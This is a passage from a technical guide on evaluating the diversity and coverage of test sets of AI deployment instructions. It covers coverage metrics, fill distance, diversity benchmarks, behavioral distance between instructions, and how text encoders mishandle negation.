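A tester can avoid clusters by giving each reference prompt its own neighborhood. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced such a measure for generated images. The radius of a neighborhood is the distance from a reference item to its *k*-th nearest neighbor among the other reference items. For *N* reference prompts *r<sub>i</sub>* with radii *ρ<sub>k</sub>*(*r<sub>i</sub>*), and test prompts *t<sub>j</sub>*, coverage is

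$$\frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{\, i : \min_j d(r_i,t_j) \le \rho_k(r_i) \,\right\}$$

Coverage is the share of reference prompts with at least one test prompt in their neighborhood. Recall, an older measure, uses neighborhoods around the generated items instead, so a few outliers with very large neighborhoods can raise the score. When Naeem and colleagues added outliers to two sets of generated images, recall rose by more than 11% and 15%, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

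Even a perfectly representative test set does not score 100%. If *M* test prompts come from the same source as the *N* reference prompts, Naeem and colleagues proved that the expected coverage is

$$1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

The uncovered fraction is the probability that a reference prompt's *k* nearest neighbors in the combined set are all reference prompts. With two large sets of equal size, each neighbor is equally likely to come from either, so this fraction is about 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. Naeem and colleagues chose *k* = 5 for 10,000 items on each side, which gives an expected coverage of 97%.

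That choice does not suit a small test set. With 1,000 reference prompts, 40 test prompts and *k* = 5, the expected coverage is 18%. Each test prompt falls in about five neighborhoods on average, so 40 test prompts fall in fewer than 200 distinct neighborhoods. The 97% in the example is a different quantity, because it counts every prompt in a reached cluster as covered. Fourteen customer service tests therefore count as covering 300 reference prompts, some of which may be far from all 14 tests.

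Raising *k* to 74 would bring the expected coverage to 95%, but it would also hide small gaps. There are only 12 crisis-support prompts, so the 74 nearest neighbors of each must include prompts from other clusters. A customer service test could then fall inside one of these neighborhoods and count as covering crisis support.

Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If a reference prompt has five exact copies, its fifth-nearest neighbor is at distance 0, so only an identical test prompt can cover it. A tester should remove duplicates from the reference set before computing the radii.

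A tester can compare the score with that of real prompts instead of aiming for 95%. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, did this for uses of a rope, lists of unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. They split human-written texts into two equal groups, used one as the reference set and the other as a baseline, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The baseline covered about 89% of the reference texts in each task. Equally large sets of model-written texts covered 35%, 39% and 47% on average.

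Yang and colleagues used one radius for all texts, the median distance to the 15th-nearest neighbor. With this radius, the models' coverage on the rope task was 40% of the human baseline. It fell to 21% with a radius at the 25th percentile of those distances and rose to 60% with one at the 75th percentile. The models covered less than people at all three radii, which is more informative than any single percentage.

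Test prompts can have high coverage without being varied in other respects. *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) points out that neighborhoods can overlap, so one generated recipe may cover several similar human ones. In a simulation in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 100% as the generated items spread out, then fell to zero when they left the neighborhoods. Diversity scores that need no reference set would reflect the increase in spread.

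### Average distance and fill distance

Neighborhood coverage counts a reference prompt as uncovered whether the nearest test prompt is just outside the cutoff or far beyond it. To avoid a cutoff, a tester can average the distances from each reference prompt to its nearest test prompt. Broestl and colleagues' basic coverage score is one minus this average. With cosine similarity, this score equals the facility-location score (a sum of similarities) in the survey by Havrilla and colleagues, divided by the number of reference items.

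Broestl and colleagues also define a weighted score, which averages the distances within each cluster and then weights the clusters by size. The weights cancel the division by cluster size, so the result always equals the basic score.

An average can hide a small group far from every test prompt. Fill distance is the largest of the distances instead:

$$h = \max_i \min_j d(r_i,t_j)$$

Suppose the 970 reference prompts in the reached clusters are on average 0.25 from their nearest test prompt and at most 0.4, while the other 30 are on average 0.65 away and at most 0.7. The overall average is then 0.262, barely above 0.25, but the fill distance is 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the reached clusters alone.

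Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, studied models that predict numbers, such as the properties of molecules. They proved that if the correct answers and the model's errors change only gradually with the input, reducing the fill distance lowers the upper limit on the worst expected error in proportion.

The same reasoning applies to safety tests if a model's failure rate changes gradually with the embedding. The failure rate on any reference prompt is then at most the failure rate on the nearest test prompt plus the fill distance times the fastest rate of change. But changing one word from "refuse" to "answer" might move an embedding by 0.02 and the failure rate by 90 percentage points. The fastest rate of change would then be at least 45 per unit of distance, and with a fill distance of 0.4, the upper limit on the failure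 rate would be far above 100% and therefore useless.

### Farthest-point selection

Finding the test set with the smallest fill distance is NP-hard, so testers use an approximation called farthest-point selection. It starts with a random prompt from the reference set, then repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already chosen. Climaco and Garcke note that the resulting fill distance is at most twice the smallest possible when measured in straight-line distance. For cosine distance between embeddings of length 1, the factor is four, because cosine distance is then half the squared straight-line distance.

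The method is fast. Climaco and Garcke used it to select 1,000 items from about 3.3 million in roughly 70 seconds. Su and colleagues used it to choose Wikipedia topics for their benchmark, so that the topics would not all come from one subject area.

It also tends to choose odd texts. For example, a pool might contain a bank helper, a mortgage helper, a coding agent and an error page saved by mistake. The bank and mortgage helpers are 0.2 apart, the coding agent is 0.6 from both, and the error page is 0.9 from the other three.

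| Step | Prompt added | Fill distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank helper | 0.9 |
| 2 | Error page | 0.6 |
| 3 | Coding agent | 0.2 |
| 4 | Mortgage helper | 0 |

The error page comes second because it is the farthest from the bank helper. *On the Interplay of Subset Selection and Informed Graph Neural Networks* (2023) explains that each new choice is the point that determines the current fill distance. A better algorithm would not solve the problem. The best possible pair also includes the error page, because any pair without it has a fill distance of 0.9.

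Removing outliers first helps, but an automatic filter might also remove the only crisis-support prompt in the pool. Broestl and colleagues use such a filter to discard test questions that seem unrelated to the documents, and show the user which ones it flagged. The tester can also report the 95th percentile of the distances along with the maximum, although in the example the distances for the 30 missed prompts would all be above that percentile.

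Farthest-point selection is better for finding unusual failures than for estimating how often a model fails. By design, it overrepresents rare prompts, so the failure rate on the chosen prompts can differ greatly from the rate on the reference set. Climaco and Garcke likewise found that farthest-point selection lowered the largest errors compared with random selection, but did not always lower the average error. The choice of first prompt affects every later choice, so it makes sense to try several starting points.

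### Gaps that coverage cannot reveal

Gaps in the tests don't lower a coverage score if the reference set has the same gaps. If the 1,000 prompts had included no crisis-support services, the same 40 tests would have scored higher, reaching six of seven clusters and 98% of the prompts, while still missing crisis support.

Rare kinds of product are nearly as easy to miss. In the collection of 407 leaked and published prompts, only five files are for search or research assistants, so a test set with no prompts for these assistants could still cover almost 99% of the files. Each file also counts equally, regardless of how many people use its product. A tester who has usage figures can weight the reference prompts accordingly, but leaked collections rarely include them.

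Cluster coverage also misses differences within a cluster. Two prompts for bank assistants may fall in the same cluster even though one requires the assistant to refuse doubtful requests and the other requires it to answer them. Testing either prompt counts as covering the cluster. A tester can check for this problem by running several prompts from one cluster and comparing the results. If the results vary about as much as they do between clusters, the clusters are a poor guide to what still needs testing.

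Klearman and colleagues made this comparison for search quality. With one search method on the medical benchmark, scores had a standard deviation of 0.31 across all queries and 0.29 within clusters, so the clusters explained only about an eighth of the variance. Using finer clusters barely reduced the standard deviation within clusters, which was 0.310 with 155 clusters and 0.304 with 669. These figures are for search queries, but they show that sensible topic clusters can leave most of the variation in results unexplained.

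Neighborhoods have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues asked two people and two language models to judge pairs of nearby texts. For fan fiction passages that counted as covered, the judges found the events clearly similar in 32% of pairs and the style in 43%, compared with 11% and 24% for uncovered passages. Coverage therefore carries some information, but most covered passages still had a nearest match that differed in events or style. Coverage of a model's internal features is one attempt to measure differences that text embeddings miss.

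### When one model writes both sets

Real deployment instructions are hard to obtain, so a tester may ask a language model to write a reference set and then ask the same model for test prompts. The coverage score will probably be high, because both sets reflect the same tendencies in the model's output. If the model rarely writes about crisis-support services, both sets will omit them, and the omission will not lower the score.

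The results of Yang and colleagues suggest this is a serious problem. The models' texts mostly covered typical human texts and missed a larger share of the unusual ones. When the output of several models was combined, each additional model added less coverage, and the combined set still covered less than the human baseline, although it contained more texts. Using a second model to write the test prompts is therefore only a partial solution.

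A less obvious kind of circularity arises when a tester selects prompts to raise the same score later used to evaluate them. Klearman and colleagues had a language model write new queries for clusters that had too few, and the share of clusters touched in the medical benchmark rose from 51% to 90%. The process chose queries partly for that purpose, so the increase mainly confirms that it worked as designed. The new queries in previously untouched clusters also exposed systematic search failures that the original benchmark had not tested, which is better evidence that the new queries were useful. Farthest-point selection is similarly circular when the tester evaluates the result by fill distance.

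Broestl and colleagues raise a related objection to test questions generated from a system's own documents. Such questions reflect what the documents contain, which may differ from what users ask.

To check for circularity, a tester can set aside some real deployment instructions before writing or selecting any prompts. If the test set covers 95% of the model-written reference set but only 60% of the real instructions at the same radius, the model-written set is probably missing much of what companies deploy. Thirty real instructions are too few to give a precise percentage, but reading the ones farthest from any test prompt can still reveal a missing kind of product.

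## Choosing a measure and reporting it

Diversity measures can rank the same two sets in opposite orders, as mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score do with sets A and B. Small invented sets can expose a formula's weaknesses, but they don't show how well it works on thousands of real texts. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures with EmbDivBench, a benchmark that applies them to text collections built so that their order from least to most diverse is known.

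### How EmbDivBench works

Each collection contains 10,000 items sorted into categories, which belong to broader groups. The collections come in series of five, and only one of Stirling's three properties changes within a series.

| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | The number of categories, from 10 to 50 | Ten groups, equal categories |
| Balance | The division of items, from equal categories to one category with 50% of the items and four with another 30% | 50 categories in ten groups |
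| Disparity | The number of groups the categories come from, from 10 to 50 | 50 equal categories |

Su and colleagues built two versions of every series. One uses random points in 384 dimensions instead of text. The points cluster around category centers, which cluster around group centers, so the researchers control the structure exactly. The other version uses sentences from English Wikipedia, with article topics as categories and broader domains as groups. For example, the topic "anthropology" belongs to the domain "humanities". The main results for these sentences use the encoder MiniLM-L6-v2.

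A good measure puts the five collections in the right order. Su and colleagues gauge this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares each collection's true rank with its rank by score. If *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the two ranks and *n* is the number of collections, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse order. With five collections, swapping two neighbors in the right order lowers it to 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The researchers built each series five times with different random choices and averaged the correlations.

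### Results on simulated points and real text

Six measures had an average correlation of at least 0.9 for all three properties on the simulated points, with little variation between repetitions: graph entropy, the Vendi score, Rényi kernel entropy, DCScore, the log-determinant and mean pairwise distance. None of the 21 measures did so on the Wikipedia sentences, where the log-determinant's correlation for disparity fell from 1.00 to 0.24 and the overall average for mean pairwise distance fell by about half.

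Su and colleagues divide the measures into four families by how they turn embeddings into a score. The best measure from each family did fairly well on real text.

| Measure | What its family uses | Mean correlation on Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Graph entropy | A graph linking the items | 0.88 |
| Cluster inertia | The shape and size of the cloud of points | 0.85 |
| Chamfer distance | Pairwise distances alone | 0.82 |
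| Vendi score | The distribution of the items | 0.77 |

Cluster inertia is the sum of squared distances between items and their cluster centers after k-means clustering. The benchmark uses 200 clusters, which is impossible with 50 prompts. With 250 prompts, most clusters would contain only one prompt and add nothing to the sum.

Graph entropy's lead over cluster inertia is small. Each average covers 15 series, so a difference of 0.03 equals four or five extra swaps of neighboring collections across all 15.

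Mean pairwise distance did worse than graph entropy, the Vendi score and Rényi kernel entropy on all three properties, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The variety series suggests why. Its sentences always come from ten domains, so about 90% of pairs cross domains whether there are 10 topics or 50. The remaining 10% all share a topic when there are 10 topics, but when there are 50, only 2% share a topic and 8% share just a domain. If sentences on the same topic are 0.75 apart on average and sentences from the same domain but different topics are 0.85 apart, the extra 40 topics raise the mean by only 0.008. A few unusually close topics could cancel that increase.

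Chamfer distance responds more strongly to the same change. Going from 10 topics to 50 reduces each topic from 1,000 sentences to 200, so a sentence's nearest neighbor tends to be farther away. A set of 50 deployment instructions is much sparser, so Chamfer distance may not have this advantage there.

Each measure responded to more than one property, so a tester cannot tell from a rise in its score whether the set has gained new kinds of prompt, become more even or spread farther apart.

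### Limits of the benchmark

The ranking of measures depends on the encoder. With MiniLM-L6-v2, graph entropy had a correlation of 0.80 for disparity, ahead of spanning-tree length at 0.68. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, graph entropy fell to 0.50. Across three encoders trained on meaning, spanning-tree length averaged 0.70 and graph entropy averaged 0.61. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM-L6-v2, reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and strong only on balance with a third encoder, E5.

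The benchmark's categories are also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not fit their topic. For instance, a sentence about where an inventor studied electronics was in the topic "prisons" because the inventor's metal detector is used there. The error rate did not change systematically within a series, so the errors probably made every order harder to detect without favoring one end. Some domains also overlap, which weakens the disparity test. For example, "history of mathematics" and "mathematician" are close in meaning but belong to different domains.

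The benchmark's texts are single sentences of 100 to 300 characters from one encyclopedia, and Su and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for longer documents. A deployment instruction of 5,000 words needs chunking or a long-context encoder, and either can dilute the differences between prompts. The benchmark also uses only one setting for each measure, such as a temperature of 1 for DCScore, and different settings might change the ranking.

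EmbDivBench's main limitation for safety testing is that its correct order on real text depends on topic. A measure does well if its score rises when sentences about anthropology are added to sentences about materials science, but this kind of difference may not matter for a test of refusals. EmbDivBench can identify measures that summarize an encoder's distances well, but it can't show that those distances matter for the test.

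### Choosing a measure for test prompts

Su and colleagues recommend different measures for different properties. The cautions in the table matter especially for small sets of prompts.

| Purpose | Recommended measure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more kinds of prompt | Chamfer distance or spanning-tree length | Copies lower Chamfer distance but leave tree length unchanged |
| Detecting uneven division among kinds | Graph entropy | Nearly identical prompts can get the highest possible score if they are equally spaced |
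| Detecting larger differences between kinds | Spanning-tree length | The correlation with the true order averaged only 0.70 |
| One general score | Graph entropy, then the Vendi score | Both depend on the number of prompts |

For a few hundred deployment instructions, the Vendi score is arguably the safer general choice, even though graph entropy did better in the benchmark. Graph entropy does not depend on the overall scale of the distances, and EmbDivBench has no series that tests this weakness by moving all the items closer together. The Vendi score does depend on scale, and testers can read it as an effective number of prompts. It was also one of only three measures that ordered the simulated collections perfectly at all five embedding sizes Su and colleagues tried. Of those three, it came second to graph entropy on Wikipedia sentences, averaged over the three encoders.

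The benchmark leaves out measures that need a reference set, so it offers no guidance on choosing a coverage score.

It is best to choose the measure before comparing any sets, because a tester who tries many combinations of the 21 measures and several available encoders can probably find one that favors the set they prefer. A tester who computes several scores should report all of them.

### Comparing scores with judgments of diversity

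Another way to evaluate a measure is to check whether its scores match readers' judgments. Zhang and colleagues did this for 12 measures, some of which compare wording and others embeddings. They used small sets of sentences that language models wrote to include given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple".

Diversity measures based on shared word sequences and those based on embeddings can rank the same sets in opposite orders. In one example, four near-paraphrases about a couple walking their dog in the park scored 0.593 on a word-sequence measure, while a set with more varied content scored 0.486. The order-0.5 Vendi score, computed from embeddings, was 1.92 for the paraphrases and 2.69 for the more varied set.

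To compare the measures on a large scale, Zhang and colleagues created sentence sets of different quality by replacing some sentences with paraphrases, asking models for sentences that made no sense, and shuffling either the nouns or all the words. GPT-4o then judged which of two sets was more diverse. Measures based on wording were reliable for well-written sets but often failed on the nonsensical and shuffled ones. Measures based on content were reliable for both.

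When the researchers asked GPT-4o to pick the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second one 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. So they had it rate each set from 1 to 5 instead, and averaged five ratings per set. Five people trained in linguistics then judged 70 pairs, and GPT-4o's judgments matched theirs 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

All 70 pairs came from the well-written sets, so this check provides little evidence about the shuffled ones. The researchers had also instructed GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as diversity. A measure that scores unusual word order as more diverse was bound to disagree with GPT-4o on the shuffled sets, so the result there partly reflects how the instructions defined diversity. That definition is sensible for test prompts because testers have no use for scrambled text.

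Su and colleagues note that human ratings are expensive, practical only for small sets, and tend to be influenced by the quality of the writing. Ratings by a model are cheaper, but they depend on which model the researchers use and how they word the question.

Judgments of either type can show whether a score matches what readers notice, which helps detect a measure that rewards gibberish or misses obvious repetition. But readers see only an instruction's text, not the responses it leads to. A tester could ask readers to predict whether two instructions would change the model's answers, but would still have to compare those predictions with actual responses.

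### Do more diverse sets reveal more failures?

A more demanding test is whether sets with higher diversity scores expose more of a model's faults. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) ran this test on image classifiers in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They used six combinations of five small neural networks and four image datasets, including handwritten digits, clothes and house numbers.

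They first checked whether each candidate measure detected obvious variety. Starting with sets of 100 images from one class, such as deer, they replaced images step by step until each set covered all ten classes. Geometric diversity, another name for the log-determinant, rose at every step. A measure based on standard deviations rose less consistently. A compression-based measure like the one in *Test Set Diameter* barely changed and took about an hour to score one set, so they dropped it.

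Aghababaeyan and colleagues then needed a way to count faults. Fifty misread images of a sloppy 7 may all result from the same weakness, so counting errors would favor a repetitive test set. They instead grouped each network's errors by image features and by the correct and predicted classes, and counted each group as one fault. This produced between 85 and 187 faults per combination.

To check the groups, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group. The networks then correctly classified 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that group, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to capture partly separate weaknesses.

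The researchers then drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and correlated each set's diversity with the number of faults it revealed. Geometric diversity had a positive and statistically significant correlation in all 30 settings. The measure based on standard deviations did in 10. Seven measures of coverage inside the network, which mostly track how strongly its units respond, had significant positive correlations in only 18 of 210 settings.

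However, the correlations for geometric diversity were modest. In four of the six combinations, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 and averaged 0.31, which means diversity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how the sets rank by faults. In preliminary experiments, diversity had no significant correlation with the plain error rate, so the finding applies only to distinct faults.

The results are also more uniform than expected. With 60 sets, chance should typically move a correlation of 0.31 up or down by about 0.12, and roughly a third of such results should miss statistical significance. A replication would be valuable before anyone relies on the 30 successes out of 30.

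Another concern is that diverse sets might reach more fault groups simply because the diversity scores and the fault groups both used features from the same image network. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the test images, including those classified correctly, and counted how many groups each set reached. In the two combinations they checked, that count had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults. This makes the explanation less likely, but a fault count that did not use the same features would be more convincing.

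### Evidence from language models

Research on language models offers some support for spreading tests out, but the results depend on what the tests vary. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo's results support choosing distant inputs when the prompt template is fixed, but a test of deployment instructions changes the instructions themselves.

Covering a list of requirements has also helped. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) studied tests for programs that language models write from a description. The method splits the description into requirements. It counts a requirement as covered if making a language model attend more to it raises the model's estimated probability that a test is consistent with the description.

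In one of their examples, the prompt describes a function that averages the whole numbers between two values, rounds the result, converts it to binary and returns −1 if the first value is larger. A faulty program leaves out the last rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of that program and pass, so code coverage shows no gap, but prompt coverage shows that no test addresses the missing rule.

Tambon and colleagues tested generated programs on two sets of programming problems. Tests generated to raise prompt coverage, meaning coverage of stated requirements, found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to run more of the code. Prompt coverage does not measure distances between embeddings. For someone testing deployment instructions, the closest equivalent is to list the rules that matter and check that at least one test addresses each.

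In red teaming, testers look for prompts that lead a model to produce harmful output. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that diversity of wording and of sentence embeddings had little correlation with the success rate, and that varied wording can hide repeated topics.

### Testing a score against a model's failures

A tester can adapt the design by Aghababaeyan and colleagues to deployment instructions. Suppose there are 400 instructions, with duplicates removed, and 20 user requests. Because a model may fail only some of the time, the tester runs every request five times under every instruction, which produces 40,000 responses. After recording the failures, the tester can evaluate any set of these instructions without running the model again.

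Before looking at any diversity scores, the tester then defines what counts as a distinct kind of failure. One kind might be revealing a customer's record to an unverified caller, and another might be giving medical doses despite a rule against it. If the model reveals records in tests with 20 different bank instructions, that counts as one kind of failure. People can read the responses and sort the failures into these kinds, or a model can sort them while people check a sample. Grouping failures by the embeddings of the instructions would be circular, because the diversity score uses the same embeddings.

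The next step is to draw perhaps 1,000 random sets of 50 instructions, compute each set's diversity score, and count the kinds of failure it reveals. Spearman's correlation between the scores and the counts shows whether more diverse sets tend to reveal more kinds of failure.

Set size affects how well known failures distinguish one set from another. A kind of failure that occurs under 80 of the 400 instructions will appear in almost every set of 50, so it can't separate them. A kind that occurs under only four will appear in about 42% of the sets. If nearly every set reveals nearly every known failure, the tester should use smaller sets.

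Statistical significance can mislead here because the tester chooses how many sets to draw. A correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant at the usual 5% level with 60 sets, but only 0.02 with 10,000. The extra sets come from the same 400 instructions, so they add no information about other instructions.

A better check is to shuffle the failure records among the instructions and recompute the correlation. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what correlations to expect when the embeddings are unrelated to failures. The tester can also shuffle only among instructions for the same type of product. If the real correlation is then no longer unusual compared with the shuffled ones, the score may be useful only because it favors test sets with more types of product, and product labels might work just as well.

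Random sets of equal size often have similar scores, which makes a real relationship hard to detect. The tester should also select some sets for high diversity and compare them with random ones. Suppose the selected sets of 50 instructions reveal 14 kinds of failure on average and random sets of 50 reveal 11. If random sets need 70 instructions to reveal 14 kinds, selecting for diversity saves 20 instructions.

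The tester can also compare the diverse sets with random sets that contain equal numbers of prompts from each type of product. If these random sets also reveal 14 kinds of failure, the embeddings have added nothing for this purpose. The failures that only the diverse sets reveal are worth reading, because they may come from corrupted files, which diversity scores tend to favor. Prompt length could also explain the result, since long instructions may give a model more rules to break, so the tester should check whether the result holds among instructions of similar length.

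The result applies only to the model, user requests and kinds of failure in the test. A score that helps find privacy failures may be useless for finding excessive refusals. Before using the score to select future tests, the tester should repeat the comparison on instructions not used to choose the measure or its settings.

### What to report

A diversity score can't be interpreted or reproduced without the choices behind it.

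| Item | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Name, version, input limit and any request given along with the text |
| Preprocessing | The part of each prompt embedded, chunking and pooling, masked names and removed passages |
| Measure and kernel | The formula, the similarity function, and settings such as bandwidth, order or number of clusters |
| Set size | The number of prompts before and after removing duplicates, and their typical length |
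| Baseline | Scores of random sets of the same size from the same pool |
| Uncertainty | How the score varies, and what the tester changed to find out |
| Nearest pairs | The closest prompts, their distances and a reader's assessment |

The formula matters because measures are named inconsistently. Su and colleagues found that "Remote-Clique" means the sum of the pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. The sum is also called "Max Dispersion" and "DistSum". The sum and the mean can rank sets of different sizes in opposite orders.

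A baseline shows whether a diversity score is high or low. Suppose 50 selected instructions have a Vendi score of 21.4, and 95% of random sets of 50 from the same pool score between 17.9 and 20.2. The selected set is then more diverse than most random sets. Another useful baseline is the score of 50 rewordings of a single instruction. If that score is 12, variation in wording alone can produce more than half of the selected set's score.

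Besides sampling error, the score may change with the encoder, the chunk size or the random seed of a clustering algorithm. Repeating the calculation with a second encoder is a reasonable minimum. The absolute scores will differ, so the tester should check whether the selected set still scores better than the random sets.

Finally, someone should read the nearest pairs. A set of 50 instructions has 1,225 pairs, but reading the closest 20 takes little time if a file comparison program highlights the differences. Some will be accidental copies, and the tester can remove one instruction from each pair. Others will be rewordings that ask for the same behavior, which are worth keeping only if the test is about wording. Others may differ in a single important rule, such as whether to refuse or answer doubtful requests. Both instructions in such a pair belong in the test set. If many of the closest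 20 pairs are of this kind, the encoder is probably missing the differences that the test is about.

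## Testing whether embedding distance tracks differences in behavior

Reading the closest pairs may suggest that an encoder misses important rules, but only the model's responses can confirm it. For each pair of instructions, the tester needs to measure how differently the model behaves under the two and compare that with the distance between their embeddings.

### Measuring behavioral distance

The behavioral distance between two deployment instructions is how much the model's responses to the same user requests differ under them. To measure it, the tester sends each request several times under each instruction and sorts the responses into kinds, such as answering, refusing and asking for clarification. If *p<sub>rk</sub>* and *q<sub>rk</sub>* are the rates of kind *k* for request *r* under the two instructions, the distance over *R* requests is

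$$D = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |p_{rk} - q_{rk}|$$

If the model refuses a request 80% of the time under one instruction and 30% of the time under the other, and otherwise answers it, the distance for that request is 0.5. A distance of 1 means the two instructions never lead to the same kind of response to the same request.

The test has to compare the model's behavior on each request. If a bank's instruction makes the model answer questions about loans and refuse questions about medicines, and a clinic's instruction does the reverse, the overall refusal rates can be equal even though the behavior is opposite.

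Responses also vary from run to run. With 20 samples per request and a true refusal rate of 0.5, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 0.11. Two runs of the same instruction would then appear 0.125 apart on average, although the true distance is 0. Adding requests makes this average steadier but doesn't lower it. Taking four times as many samples per request halves it.

To correct for this noise, the tester can run every instruction twice and subtract the average difference between repeated runs. This works well for instructions that lead to similar behavior, but it overcorrects for instructions that lead to different behavior. If the true rates are 0.25 and 0.75, the measured difference averages about 0.5, which is close to the true difference, and subtracting the noise of about 0.11 lowers it to 0.39.

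Squared differences avoid the problem. For rates measured from *n* samples each, the expected squared difference is

$$E\left[(\hat{p}-\hat{q})^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

The last two terms equal the expected squared difference between repeated runs, averaged over the two instructions. Subtracting that average gives an unbiased estimate of the true squared difference. Some estimates will be slightly negative, and the tester should keep the negative values when averaging, because setting them to zero would bring back the upward bias.

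The test requests must allow different responses. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared responses under an original system prompt, a paraphrase and an unrelated prompt from the same field. The choice of prompt explained 43% of the variation in response similarity for school math problems, but less than 2% for multi-subject exam questions, most of which have one accepted answer. A tester who used only such exam questions might conclude that the system prompt hardly matters.

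Errors in sorting responses also matter. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a language model to sort responses into six kinds, and a human rater agreed with its labels for 72 of 105 responses. The rater labeled 27 responses as safe help, meaning a limited answer or a safe alternative, but the model gave only five of them the same label. On review, both the rater and the model seemed to have made mistakes. A tester can merge kinds that are hard to tell apart, which makes the distance more reliable but less detailed.

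### What embeddings do well

Measuring behavioral distance between 30 instructions, using 40 requests and 20 samples for each pair of instruction and request, takes 24,000 responses, or 48,000 with repeated runs. Embedding the same instructions takes seconds. The tester also doesn't need to list kinds of response, choose requests or have access to the model, so they can compare instructions before the model is available.

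Embeddings are also good at finding near-duplicates. Two identical instructions have an embedding distance of 0 and a true behavioral distance of 0. A tester can quickly find two instructions that differ in only a few words and read the difference.

Topic is often relevant to behavior too. If a user asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller, a model acting as a hospital pharmacist's assistant should probably answer, while a homework helper for young children should refer the child to an adult. The distance between the embeddings of these two instructions reflects a difference in what the model should do. Different products also attract different user requests. A behavioral distance doesn't measure this difference because it compares both instructions on the same requests.

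*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) uses MiniLM-L6-v2 to match story prompts with their nearest neighbors, but cautions that two prompts with similar meanings may not set the same task.

### Negation and other short rules

Encoders often place a sentence close to its own negation. In one example from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), people rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning, at 0.96 out of 1. Most encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to this paraphrase.

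| Encoder | Similarity to the negation | Similarity to the paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
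| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The encoders do better on average than in this example. Cao repeated the comparison on a public dataset of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. The encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 23% of pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, 52% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and 99% of pairs rated below 0.2. The encoders therefore treat a negation roughly like a sentence on the same topic with some important information changed.

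*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax", but 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". The paper also used a search benchmark in which two queries differ by a negation and each has its own correct document. Guessing gets both queries right 25% of the time, but the encoder did so 8% of the time. An encoder that ignores the negation prefers the same document for both queries, so it never gets both right.

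Further training can reduce the problem. Truong and colleagues trained the encoder to place sentences far from their negations and close to versions with words such as "probably". Its similarity for the hoax sentence fell to 0.39, and its score on the search benchmark rose to 41%. But its average score on clustering tasks fell from 43.7 to 36.9, so it may be worse for measuring cluster coverage. Cao improved results without retraining by giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases. A tester could use the reweighted embeddings to compare rules and the original ones to compare topics.

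Both studies used encoders that were available by 2025, and newer ones may do better. The sentences they tested were also much shorter than deployment instructions. The problem is probably worse for longer prompts, because a changed rule affects their embeddings less.

A few words can change what a model should do, whether they express a negation, a permission, an exception, a priority or a limit.

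| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | You may discuss other customers' orders. | You may not discuss other customers' orders. |
| Exception | Never reveal account details. | Never reveal account details, except to verified customers. |
| Priority | If a request conflicts with these rules, follow the rules. | If a request conflicts with these rules, follow the request. |
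| Limit | Approve refunds up to $50 without review. | Approve refunds up to $5,000 without review. |

Each row is a minimal contrast pair, meaning two almost identically worded instructions that ask for different behavior. The cited studies mainly tested negation, so it is less clear how well encoders separate the instructions in the other three types of pair.

### How much short instructions change behavior

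Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 72 instructions, mostly one to three sentences long, on 13 models. Their experiment shows that models do not largely ignore short rules, so small differences in text can matter.

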